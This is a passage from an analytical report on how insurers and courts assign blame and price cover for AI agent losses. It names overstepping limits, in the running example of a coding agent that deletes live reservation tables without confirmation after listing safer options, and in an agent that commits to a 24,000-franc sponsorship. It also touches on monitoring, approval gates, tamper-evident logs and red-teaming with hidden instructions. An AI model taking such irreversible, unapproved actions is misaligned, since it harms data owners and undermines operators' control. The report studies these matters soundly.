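A rerun can also help separate the developer's responsibility from the model provider's. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the bare model, without the software the developer built around it. The bare model can't reach a database, so the investigator would give it the same conversation and see which command it produces next. If the complete agent produces a command to delete the tables in 40 of 100 attempts and the bare model does so in only 2, the developer's instructions or tools have made deletion much more likely. If the bare model does so in 38, most of the problem is in the model.

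One rerun would prove very little, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If the agent deletes tables once in 10,000 tasks, even an investigator who reran 100 ordinary imports would have a 99% chance of seeing no deletion. Restarting the agent from just before the deletion, with the same conflicting records, would be a better test. But in the booking example the agent deleted those records, and the operator had no separate backup. The provider may also have withdrawn that version of the model.

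If the investigator asked the agent why it deleted the tables, the agent would probably give a fluent answer, but it would write that answer after the event, and the answer might not match what produced the command. Researchers are developing tools that examine a model's internal processing, but Trout and colleagues don't expect investigators to be able to use them soon. The tools are immature and require access to the model that providers would be reluctant to give.

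A full investigation is also expensive, and Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify reruns on the bare model. If a deletion costs $40,000, the insurer will probably read the log, talk to the engineer and choose a label for the loss.

That shortcut is likely to lead insurers to classify losses as operator error. The operator holds the permissions and the engineer's instructions, and its policy normally requires it to cooperate with its insurer. The developer holds the built-in instructions, and the provider holds the model. Neither has to help the operator's insurer unless a contract or a court requires it. The insurer may suspect a product defect, and could recover its money from the developer if it proved one, but it can most easily get evidence about its own customer.

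Investigators mostly identify autonomous action by ruling out the operator and the product. One finding in the last column, that the agent listed safer options and then chose deletion, is fairly direct evidence of it. The others show only that the operator and the product seem not to have been at fault. Less thorough investigations will therefore make more losses appear to be the agent's doing.

### When all three labels fit

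Several of these findings can be true at once. The operator might have given the agent access it didn't need, the developer's approval screen might have been misleading, and the model might delete the data in two out of five attempts. Fixing any one of these problems could have saved the data.

An insurer that covers any accident to the operator's own data doesn't need to establish what caused the loss, but in a liability claim a court may have to divide the blame. If it put 60% of a $9 million claim on the operator and 40% on the developer, they would owe $5.4 million and $3.6 million, although their contract might change the split. In some US states, the hotels making the claim could collect the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the cost between themselves.

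### Who loses when the log is missing

A missing log hurts whichever party has to prove its case. The hotels have to prove their claim against the operator, but if the operator's insurer relies on an AI exclusion, the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies. Under a policy like Cowbell's, the operator has to show that an "AI Incident" happened, so it may lose its cover if it kept poor records.

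Courts can partly remedy missing evidence by drawing an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that the evidence would have harmed the party that failed to produce it. Rivers drew one against Air Canada, but about the price of a bereavement fare, not the chatbot. The EU directive goes further by letting a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

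These remedies work only if the other side knows what to ask for. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its agents with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The state also says OpenAI learned of the break-in days later, from Hugging Face. If a state with subpoena powers finds it hard to get the records, a small operator's insurer will probably find it harder. Lawyers may also limit what investigators write down.

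### Two proposals for assigning responsibility

Yiheng Yao of Stanford would use the log to decide which existing legal rule applies. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, classifies the harmful step instead of the whole incident, by asking four questions:

1. Did a human give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or commands connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
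4. Was the step high-risk (irreversible or harmful to others, for example), and did the agent take it without confirmation?

In the booking example, the answer to all four questions is yes. The engineer wanted the import repaired, deleting the old records removed the conflict, the credentials allowed the deletion, and nobody confirmed it. Yao would treat the deletion as the agent's own method of reaching a human's goal. The closest legal comparison is an independent contractor, whose client chooses the result but not the method, and usually isn't liable for the method. Liability would therefore tend to fall on the developer, or on whoever deployed the agent without proper limits. An operator that knowingly gave the agent sweeping powers could share the blame.

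Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" only for an agent that replaces the human's goal with one of its own. Yao compares such an agent to an employee who abandons the job to do something else, for which the employer isn't liable. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. The booking agent didn't drift in this sense, because it was still trying to finish the import. An insurer and a court using Yao's method could therefore both say that the agent acted on its own but mean different things.

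Yao also describes a real case in which an AI agent, asked by a user to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, agreed overnight to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao calls this an unauthorised method rather than drift, because the sponsorship was a way of getting the user to Davos. Yao would require agents to get confirmation before steps like this, and would treat missing logs as evidence of a defective design.

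A client can let a contractor decide how to do the work partly because the contractor is a separate business that can buy insurance, pay damages and refuse a dangerous job. A coding agent can't do any of these things, which weakens the comparison. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, but it was the operator, not the booking agent's developer, that saw the hotels' database and chose the credentials. The operator was also arguably the company that deployed the agent, so this method could still attribute the loss to operator error.

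Yao also matches these categories to types of insurance, assigning contractor-like cases to product liability cover. That cover would apply to the burst hotel pipes but not to the booking deletion, which caused no physical damage. Yao says the framework hasn't been tested against court rulings.

Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" starts with the agent's behaviour and works back to the people responsible. They propose substitutes for the mental states that courts look for in humans. The agent's pursuit of a goal stands in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. A diagram links the people, companies and AI systems involved, so that a court can divide blame among developers, deployers and users.

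For the booking deletion, the court would see that the agent was trying to finish the import. It would check whether the agent had predicted that live reservations would be lost, and whether anything in its design should have stopped it. The diagram would run from the model provider through the developer and the operator to the deleted tables. This could be especially useful when one agent starts several others, as in Mukherjee and Chang's example of a report-writing agent that creates helpers to copy protected material.

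An agent may foresee something that no person does. Suppose an agent writes "this will remove current reservations" in its log two seconds before deleting them. Nobody at the operator or the developer could have read that line in time. If a court treats it as the company's own foresight, the company becomes liable for almost any loss its agent predicts. Otherwise, the court still has to ask what people at the company knew months earlier, which is the ordinary negligence question.

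### Evidence that would settle the question

Published claim files would help the most if they included the log, the permissions, any rerun results, the insurer's decision and the amount paid. Researchers could give the same 20 files to claims handlers at several insurers and compare the causes they assigned. If the handlers mostly agreed, the evidence would be good enough to support prices and exclusions based on cause. If they split evenly, buyers of a policy that depends on the cause would have very little certainty about what it covered.

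Insurers would also need a common way to record incidents. Trout and colleagues recommend requiring a structured report before an insurer settles a major claim. It would cover the system's design, the circumstances, and the agent's errors in observing, reasoning or acting. A report on the booking deletion could list the misleading approval screen, the conflicting records and the agent's mistaken belief that old records were disposable. A structured report seems better than a single cause code because it can include several causes.

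Courts could answer two narrower questions, namely when a California defendant's argument that an agent's action was unforeseeable becomes the banned defence, and whether an agent with valid credentials can gain "unauthorised access" under a cyber policy. Those rulings will probably be slow to come, because most liability claims settle before a judge decides what caused the loss. Mobley's case began in 2023, and the court is still considering who can sue together.

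## Who gains from taking care under each label

Operators and developers decide how much to spend on safety long before a court or an insurer decides what caused a loss. They base their spending partly on who they expect to pay for losses.

### When an operator buys monitoring

As an invented example, suppose the booking operator has a 4% chance each year of a $2 million loss caused by its agent, and would have to pay no matter who was at fault. Its expected loss is $80,000 a year. A service that watches the agent's commands and pauses dangerous ones costs $30,000 a year and would halve the chance of a loss. That would save $40,000 a year in expected losses, so the service is worth buying. But the operator will compare the $30,000 with only the part of the saving that it keeps.

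| Operator | Cost of a loss to the operator | Yearly saving from monitoring | Worth $30,000 to the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, no insurance | $2 million | $40,000 | Yes |
| $500,000 in assets, no insurance | $500,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Insured, $100,000 retention, flat premium | $100,000 | $2,000 | No |
| Same retention, $100,000 premium, 25% discount for monitoring | $100,000 | $27,000 | No |
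| Same retention and premium, 28% discount | $100,000 | $30,000 | Breaks even |

The operator with $500,000 is judgment-proof, so it ignores three-quarters of the loss. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that companies in this position tend to take too little care and have less reason to buy liability insurance. If this operator bought full cover, three-quarters of its premium would pay for losses it would never bear itself.

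The insured operator saves only an expected $2,000 (2% of its $100,000 retention), while its insurer's expected claims fall from $76,000 to $38,000. Both companies would therefore gain from any discount between $28,000 and $38,000, but the insurer needs to know that the operator is really monitoring the agent. Shavell distinguishes safety devices, which an insurer can check easily, from behaviour, such as how well a power company trains its staff. Monitoring an agent involves both. An insurer can confirm that the operator has installed the software, but it can't easily tell whether anyone responds to an alert at 3 a.m.

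*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other ways for insurers to limit moral hazard, including retentions, safety conditions and refusing claims from companies that break the policy's terms. A higher retention alone wouldn't work well here. At a flat premium, it would have to reach $1.5 million before the operator bought monitoring, which would leave only $500,000 of the loss insured.

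A government could also require small operators to buy insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken it when they can't. In the example, flat-priced insurance would cut the small operator's saving from $10,000 to $2,000. With a discount of more than $28,000, the operator would buy the monitoring.

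### When the developer can prevent the loss too

Suppose the agent's developer could also spend $500,000 a year, or $5,000 for each of its 100 customers, on testing before each release, and that this would cut the chance of a loss by a fifth. Without any precautions, the expected loss is $80,000 per operator. Monitoring alone brings the total cost of precautions and expected losses down to $70,000, testing alone to $69,000, and both together to $67,000, so ideally both companies would take care.

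The developer and the operator won't both take care if one always pays for the whole loss and the other has nothing at stake. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys models in which an injurer and a victim can both make an accident less likely. In these models, the victim takes no care if the injurer always pays in full. Both take care if a careless victim loses the right to compensation, or under a negligence rule, where the injurer pays only if it was careless. When the loss is to the operator's own data, the operator is the victim and the developer is the possible injurer.

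Some earlier legal scholars wanted to put the whole loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could prevent the accident most cheaply. Shavell points out that this assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Testing and monitoring each prevent only some deletions, so choosing one label for every loss would give up part of the benefit.

Splitting each loss in fixed shares doesn't solve the problem. If the operator always paid 60%, monitoring a well-tested agent would save it $19,200 a year but cost $30,000. The shares need to depend on how careful each company was. If a court made only the careless company pay the hotels, an operator that skipped monitoring while the developer tested properly would face the full expected loss of $64,000, so it would gain by spending $30,000 on monitoring to avoid that liability.

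To decide how much care was reasonable, the court would need to know how much each precaution reduces the chance of a loss, and nobody has good figures on that for agents. Shavell's basic model also assumes that the parties are strangers, but an operator and a developer have a contract and can agree in advance who pays.

The table below compares the incentives to take care under each label. Autonomous action needs three rows because its effect depends on insurance.

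| Label | Testing before release | Monitoring in use | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator error | Pays off if buyers can recognise a tested agent | Pays off for a solvent operator | Helps the operator show care, even if it stops few losses |
| Product defect | Pays off for the developer | Pays off if careless operators get less compensation | Developer gains by adding it; operator gains little by using it carefully |
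| Autonomous action, no insurance | Pays off if buyers can recognise a tested agent | Protects the operator's own data | Protects the operator's own data if it works |
| Autonomous action, flat premium | Barely pays off | Saves only part of the retention | Saves only part of the retention |
| Autonomous action, premium based on care | Pays off if insurers charge less for tested agents | Pays off if the discount is large enough | Pays off if the insurer gives credit for it |

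### Operator error

An operator that expects to be blamed has a good reason to supervise its agent. That reason can be stronger for the hotels' claim than the first example suggests, because an operator that took reasonable care may owe nothing. If a court accepts monitoring as reasonable care, monitoring removes the whole expected liability of $80,000. Shavell found that this defense also gives smaller companies more reason to take care. An operator would need $1.5 million in assets for monitoring to be worth buying if it always had to pay, but only $750,000 if monitoring protected it from liability.

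The developer has less reason to test when operators pay for losses, although operators' demand for safe products can partly make up for this. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) models a competitive market in which people use a product that can injure others. In the model, users who can pay for all the harm take proper care and also demand safe products. In the example, a solvent operator that already monitors its agent would pay $5,000 more for a tested one, because testing would save it another $8,000 a year.

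Hay and Spier assume that buyers can see exactly how safe a product is. An operator can't easily see how safe a coding agent is, because a good demonstration is weak evidence about rare deletions. A small operator might not pay for testing even if it could see the results. One with $500,000 in assets and no monitoring would save only $4,000 a year.

When users can't pay in full, Hay and Spier suggest making the manufacturer responsible for the shortfall. The developer would then owe $1.5 million after a $2 million loss, and testing would save it $12,000 per small customer. The operator would still buy too little monitoring. Hay and Spier warn that this rule can also backfire if higher prices lead careful customers to stop buying the product while careless ones keep using it.

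Blaming operators also encourages them to require human approval, since a record of someone clicking "approve" is easy to show a court. Those clicks may not prevent much harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

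If those rates applied to the booking operator, human approval would reduce its expected loss by about $10,900 a year, and the automated check would reduce it by about $71,200. The true gap may be smaller, because Anthropic was defending a change to its own product and the testers weren't protecting their own databases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which would include deleting a hotel group's reservations.

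Developers' own accounts suggest a similar problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, so awareness may not be enough to prevent it. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey can't show what caused the difference.

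Approval requests can also hide the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the request was uninformative, often because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. An insurer that saw only the approval record might call this operator error, and the developer would have little reason to improve the approval screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory or retrieval system that caused the mistake is not.

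### Product defect

If developers pay, they have a direct reason to test their agents. In the example, testing would cost the developer $5,000 and save it $16,000 for each customer that doesn't monitor. A liable developer may pass on the cost by raising its prices, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) predicts model providers will do through access fees. But the developer would still gain from preventing a claim that its competitors would have to pay.

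The label also encourages developers to add warnings and confirmation steps. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard requires an agent to get confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose uncertainty, check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident records. A court could check for these features without judging how the model works. But a developer could add all of them and still skip the expensive tests that would show how often its agent deletes live data.

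The operator loses much of its reason to monitor the agent. If the developer compensates the operator in full, spending $30,000 on monitoring saves the operator nothing. It may still want to avoid angry customers and a week of rebuilding tables, but it would want that under any label. Reducing a careless operator's compensation would restore part of the incentive to monitor.

Yao would let an informed and specific waiver increase a user's share of the blame when the user knowingly switches an agent to an autonomous mode, but general permission to act wouldn't cover every serious action. If a general warning were enough, the developer could issue one, usually for less than the cost of a test, and move the loss back to the operator without making the agent safer.

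### Autonomous action

If nobody was negligent and the product wasn't defective, whoever suffers the loss bears it unless a contract or an insurance policy shifts it to someone else. An uninsured operator has to rebuild its own data, so it has a reason to monitor the agent. But the hotels may have to bear the full cost of their lost bookings, in which case neither the operator nor the developer gains from preventing that loss.

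Insurance can strengthen or weaken these incentives. If a policy covers an agent's actions at a flat premium, the operator's only gain from taking care is the $2,000 it saves on its retention. The developer also has little reason to test, because without a negligent company or a defective product, the insurer has no one to recover the money from. If courts and insurers applied this label broadly, both companies could save money by taking less care.

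A policy with the right prices could reward both monitoring and testing. The insurer could offer at least $28,000 off for monitoring and charge less for agents that passed a reliable test. Even if the operator already monitors its agent, testing would reduce the insurer's expected claims by $7,600 a year. The insurer could pass on enough of this to cover the $5,000 that testing adds to the agent's price. Operators would then prefer tested agents, and the developer would gain customers by testing even though it never paid for a deletion. This depends on whether insurers can tell a good test from a bad one, and on how premiums respond in practice.

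### Approvals that mainly move blame

The same incentives may affect how companies document and describe their agents. A developer could add approval steps mainly so that a customer's employee takes the blame if something goes wrong. This is an inference from the incentives, with no direct evidence that any developer has added them for that reason.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who takes the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice about medicine. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame when a larger system fails.

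An experiment with mock jurors gives some evidence that moving blame could work. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the US to divide fault for accidents involving AI, including one in which an AI system deleted business data. About 36% of participants who passed a comprehension check put some blame on the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

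In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, some of that blame went to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company providing the AI. This measure is generous because it includes people who simply increased everyone else's share in proportion. In 27% of responses, the user or the victim received more than a proportional increase. One participant put most of the blame on the AI because it had deleted data "without checking with anyone first". That suggests an approval step might change how jurors see a case, but the experiment didn't test one.

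In August 2026, however, Anthropic began replacing approval requests with its automated check by default for many users, so there are fewer approvals to blame customers for. Insurers and courts could also discourage approvals given without real review by asking how often the people approving commands stop a dangerous one. An operator could measure this by planting harmless test commands, as Anthropic did in its study.

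Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that a victim could collect full damages from any one of them. A developer that shared the fault would gain less by shifting blame to a small operator, because it might have to pay the operator's share too.

### Thinner logs

Suppose the booking operator's policy has an AI exclusion, and keeping a full log raises the insurer's chance of proving that it applies from 30% to 90%. With a 4% annual chance of a loss and $1.9 million of cover at stake, the log would cost the operator an expected $45,600 a year in lost cover. The operator might then keep fewer records, or avoid monitoring because it creates records. This too is an inference, and the figures are invented.

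Lawsuits seem to prompt similar behaviour. Trout and colleagues say that in cyber insurance, lawyers' efforts to limit liability have led companies to bury investigators' findings. *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, advises companies to keep a long-term record of what an agent did but to store its written reasoning separately, on a different retention schedule. The post's reason is that old reasoning is of little use to engineers but valuable to opponents in court. One blog can't show what most companies do. But if the booking operator discarded its agent's reasoning early, it could lose the evidence that the agent had considered safer options and chosen deletion.

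Many logs are probably thin for innocent reasons. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that many AI developers keep logs briefly or not at all, and that logs often contain personal or confidential information. In the experiments in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent without special controls assembled and discarded 219 ineligible contacts, and the only record was a transcript that nobody kept. A claims handler who finds no log therefore shouldn't assume that the operator was hiding something.

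The law already gives companies some reason to keep records. K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026) says US courts can require companies to hand over relevant AI prompts, outputs and activity logs. Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) describes UK courts imposing costs, drawing adverse inferences and, in serious cases, throwing out claims when a party failed to preserve evidence. These penalties apply after the duty to preserve evidence has begun, so they may not apply to a company that never made a record.

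According to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and companies that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. The booking agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Yao would go further and make whoever controlled the logging prove its case when records are missing.

Insurers can also make logging a condition of cover. Requiring a copy outside the operator's control would help, because tamper-proofing a log doesn't restore what was left out of it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. The software running an agent logged its own activity, and a chain of codes protected the log by revealing later edits. This log exposed none of the 28, while a log kept outside that software exposed all of them.

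### Calling an agent an assistant

Zhu calls an agent's autonomy a "first-order rating variable", meaning that it should strongly affect the premium because it influences both how often losses happen and how large they are. If insurers follow this advice, companies may understate their agents' autonomy, though this is another inference. Developers also have a reason to overstate it, since many advertise autonomy to attract customers.

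A description can also be wrong without anyone lying. On Zhu's scale, a "tool-enabled copilot" prepares actions but leaves important decisions to a person, while an "autonomous digital agent" can carry out actions itself. The same coding product can be either, depending on its settings. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. An operator could tell its insurer in good faith that the product requires approval, even though its engineers had turned that setting off.

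Zhu wants insurers to ask what an agent can change and which actions need approval, instead of whether a company uses AI. Precise answers are harder to fudge and easier to check against the log after a loss. If a false answer mattered to a US insurer's decision to offer cover, the insurer can often void the policy from the start.

This penalty deters lying only if the insurer is likely to discover the lie and the operator has enough to lose. Suppose that calling its agent an assistant saves an operator $20,000 in premium. If the insurer always discovered the lie after a loss, a solvent operator would lose $1.9 million of cover, an expected cost of $76,000 a year. It would gain by lying only if the insurer missed about three-quarters or more of these lies. An operator with $500,000 in assets would have to pay the first $100,000 of a loss anyway, so lying puts only the other $400,000 at risk.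 Its expected cost is $16,000, so it would gain by lying even if the insurer always found out. To deter that operator, the insurer would have to check the agent's permissions before selling the policy.

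## Do premiums and terms respond to testing, monitoring and oversight?

An insurer can't give a discount for an approval step it has never asked about. Insurers rarely publish how they set premiums, so their application forms are some of the best available evidence of what affects the price of covering an AI agent.

### What insurers ask now

The *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application* is a form for companies that sell AI software. It doesn't name the insurer. According to its introduction, the answers influence whether underwriters offer cover, how broad the cover is and what it costs. As in cyber insurance, the security questions ask whether the company uses multi-factor authentication, fixes known flaws, trains its staff, and keeps separate backups that it regularly practises restoring.

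The questions about AI include whether the company builds its own models or relies on someone else's, whether it collects data from the web, and whether customers can change models or deploy agents on its systems. The developer of the booking agent could answer them all truthfully, and the insurer still wouldn't know whether the agent can delete a table without asking.

On one application, Philadelphia Indemnity asks what percentage of a company's revenue comes from AI software or services, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. A company that sells an agent for drafting emails and one that sells an agent for making payments could both answer 80%.

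Resilience asks whether people check AI outputs, Cowbell assesses monitoring, autonomy and governance, and Armilla reviews each system it insures. None of these insurers seems to have published how much a good assessment lowers the premium. Chubb suggests that brokers ask what evidence of board oversight and governance insurers expect, so a company probably has to ask to find out.

Researchers have proposed much more specific questions. Zhu wants premiums to depend mainly on what an agent has permission to do and less on the company's revenue. Trout and colleagues would also ask for records of near misses and of how often human reviewers overrule the agent. The table combines the two sets of proposals.

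| Subject | Questions insurers are known to ask | Proposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Do AI systems run without human review? | Does the agent recommend actions or carry them out? |
| Permissions | Can customers deploy agents on the company's systems? | Can the agent move money, change live systems or contact outsiders? |
| Approval gates | Do people check AI outputs? | Which actions need approval, and how often do reviewers say no? |
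| Logs | No example among the questions above | Can the company produce its agent's commands, approvals and model versions? |
| Rollback | Does the company keep separate backups and test them? | Can the company show that it can undo the agent's changes? |
| Incident history | Could any known incident lead to a claim? Has there been legal action in the past five years? | What has the agent done wrong, including near misses? |

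Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful information is about the people in charge of the agents. An underwriter could ask who manages AI risk, what powers they have, and whether they can explain the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The rule protects against attackers who hide instructions in what an agent reads. But a booking agent that handled only trusted records would satisfy the rule and could still delete the hotels' tables, so the underwriter would have to ask about deletions too.

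Insurers seem to need to ask policyholders better questions about how they manage AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people about different things, and insured companies may be better run than average, so the underwriters could be less overconfident than this comparison suggests.

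### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues propose a simple formula for pricing an agent:

**Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

The first three terms give the expected loss. *Severity* is the cost of an incident, *probability* is the chance of one each time the agent is used, and *exposure* is how much the company uses it. Insurers usually estimate exposure from revenue or company size, but a large firm might use one agent to summarise documents while a small one runs its whole business on agents. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure usage directly, as car insurers do with devices that record how far someone drives.

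The next three terms adjust the expected loss. *System specifications* covers the agent's design and safeguards. An agent whose architecture keeps outside text from controlling its actions should get a lower rate than one with a filter meant to catch malicious text. *Sector* reflects that the same error usually costs more in finance than in managing a shop's stock. *Accumulation loading* is an extra charge for accumulation risk. Dividing by one minus the profit margin then makes the profit a fixed share of the premium.

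The figures below apply the formula to the booking operator. All are invented except the $1.9 million an insurer would pay on a $2 million loss after a $100,000 retention.

| Term | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Severity × probability × exposure | $1.9 million × 1 in 250,000 tasks × 10,000 tasks a year | $76,000 |
| System specifications | 0.75, for good safeguards | $57,000 |
| Sector | 1.25 | $71,250 |
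| Accumulation loading | 1.2 | $85,500 |
| Profit margin | 5% | $90,000 |

Without the credit for safeguards, the premium would be $120,000. The $30,000 saving would be just enough to make the monitoring service in the earlier example worth buying.

The formula could easily count the same safeguard twice. Suppose monitoring stops half of all bad deletions. If the insurer tests the agent with monitoring on, the measured probability falls to 1 in 500,000 and the premium to $60,000. If it then applies the 0.75 credit for monitoring, it charges $45,000 for a risk it should price at $60,000. An insurer would need to give the credit only for precautions its tests don't measure, such as a separate backup.

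The formula also omits the insurer's expenses, which could be large if it tests every agent. Tests and audits costing $20,000 a year would take up more than a fifth of the $90,000 premium and would be twice a $10,000 premium. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that thorough underwriting currently takes too much work for many customers. They hope that model providers and cloud companies will eventually supply the information automatically, including which tools an agent uses and how often it writes to outside systems. An insurer with that data could see that the booking operator had given its agent access to the live database in March, even if the operator's answers in January were accurate.

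### Tests in place of claims

Because there are so few claims, Trout and colleagues suggest basing initial estimates of severity on the cost of similar accidents that didn't involve AI. The hotels' loss depends on how long their reservations are missing, so an insurer can learn from past cases in which employees deleted databases.

*Red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail, would show how much worse an agent's failures could be. Testers might hide instructions in a file to see whether the booking agent would delete the backups too. They should also try long conversations, because Trout and colleagues report that an agent that first refuses a harmful request often becomes less firm by the tenth exchange.

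Red teaming seems unable to set an upper limit on severity, although Trout and colleagues say it can. If the testers get the agent to delete the backups, the insurer knows that the worst loss is at least that bad, but if they fail, a more skilful tester might still succeed. The agent's permissions provide a firmer limit, since an agent that can't reach the backups can't delete them.

Insurers would use *performance evaluations* instead of claims data to estimate the probability of a loss. Testers give the agent tasks like those it will do in real use, without trying to trick it, and count how often it fails. These tests measure the current version of one system, whereas claims data would describe a mixture of older ones. Two products built on the same model can have very different failure rates because their instructions, tools and safeguards differ.

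A clean test record, like a clean claims record, proves little about rare failures. Testers would need about 750,000 imports without a bad deletion to be 95% confident that bad deletions happen in fewer than 1 in 250,000 imports.

Testers could run fewer tests by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose old and new records conflict in 1 of every 1,000 imports, and the agent wrongly deletes tables in 4 of every 1,000 such conflicts. Conflicts would then lead to wrongful deletions in 1 of every 250,000 imports. Ten thousand test imports with conflicting records would produce about 40 deletions, enough for a rough estimate of the second rate. But the operator would have to supply the first rate from its own data, and the testers would have to know already that conflicting records are dangerous. They will often learn that from an earlier accident, so insurers still need incident reports.

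Trout and colleagues also recommend *chaos testing* for groups of agents. Testers make one agent produce false data or broken commands and see whether the others catch the problem or spread it. Testers learn more from all of these tests when they have deeper access to the system, so the researchers want insurers to charge meaningfully less to companies that grant this access.

### AIUC-1

The insurance start-up AIUC released AIUC-1, its safety standard for agents, in 2025. To become certified, a company must pass an audit of its safeguards and practices, and its agent must reach set scores in performance tests. The tests are repeated every quarter and the full audit every year. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so the requirements may change from one round of tests to the next.

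Trout and colleagues compare it with ISO 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, not the Insurance Services Office, which writes policy forms.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Agents and other products built on language models | All machine learning systems |
| Main concern | How the product behaves and how its company manages it | How an organisation manages AI |
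| Testing | Must reach set scores every quarter | Required, with no set scores |
| Revision | Quarterly | Probably about every five years |
| Invented facts ("hallucinations") | Requires specific safeguards, such as citations for users | Doesn't mention them |

An underwriter would learn more about a particular agent from AIUC-1 than from ISO 42001, because AIUC-1's tests produce scores that could go into the pricing formula. ISO 42001 applies to many more kinds of AI and doesn't require a company to keep up with constant revisions. Trout and colleagues concede that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome. Neither certificate would settle a negligence claim in most US courts, which Trout and colleagues expect to rely more on a free framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

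Cristian Trout, the lead author of this comparison, works for AIUC, which owns AIUC-1 and sells insurance for agents. The paper discloses the conflict and says that three of its authors are AIUC employees, but its author list shows four with that affiliation. They include Rune Kvist, the chief executive, and Rajiv Dattani, another co-founder. The authors say they judged every standard on the same points using its published text, and that co-authors from outside AIUC checked the section for accuracy and fairness. But the choice of points also matters, and AIUC-1 is the only standard in the comparison that gets a "yes" for setting performance scores.

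Another problem is that AIUC plans to offer the standard, the audits and the insurance together. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have good reason to demand honest audits because they lose money when an unsafe customer passes. That reason is strongest for a company that pays the claims. But other insurers carry the risk of AIUC's policies, and AIUC could gain customers by making the certificate easier to earn. Those insurers could limit the problem by checking the audits themselves or tying AIUC's pay to later claims.

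A certificate for the agent also gives an insurer little information about how a customer uses it. Trout and colleagues compare two certified agents, one that trades for a brokerage and one that summarises documents for a law firm. The insurer would have to price them very differently even if both used the same model and safeguards. Similarly, the booking agent's developer could hold a certificate while the operator gave the agent access it didn't need.

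### From an agent's log to an expected loss

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing an agent's insurance from its *trace*, the log of its commands and messages. The price is set for each combination of customer, task and trace, because a command that is harmless on a test system can cause heavy losses at a bank. The method judges risk using fixed rules that a customer or claims adjuster can inspect, rather than a language model.

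The software first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores the action on five points:

- how hard it would be to reverse
- how much it could affect
- how uncertain the agent is
- when in the task it happens
- how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss

The risk score is the first score, irreversibility, multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four, so an action that changes nothing gets a risk score of zero. A permanent deletion scores 1.00 for irreversibility, and one that the company can restore scores 0.70. If the booking operator had kept a separate backup, the risk score for the deletion would therefore have been 30% lower.

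In the worked example, a company asks a coding agent to fix how its software reads dates and then update a live database. The agent runs the update without testing it on a copy first.

| Agent's action | Irreversibility | Risk score | Estimated chance of a loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads six sets of files | 0.00 | 0.000 | 4.7% |
| Edits the software | 0.15 | 0.081 | 5.9% |
| Runs tests | 0.00 | 0.000 | 5.9% |
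| Updates the live database | 0.90 | 0.621 | 22.6% |
| Checks the result | 0.00 | 0.000 | 22.1% |

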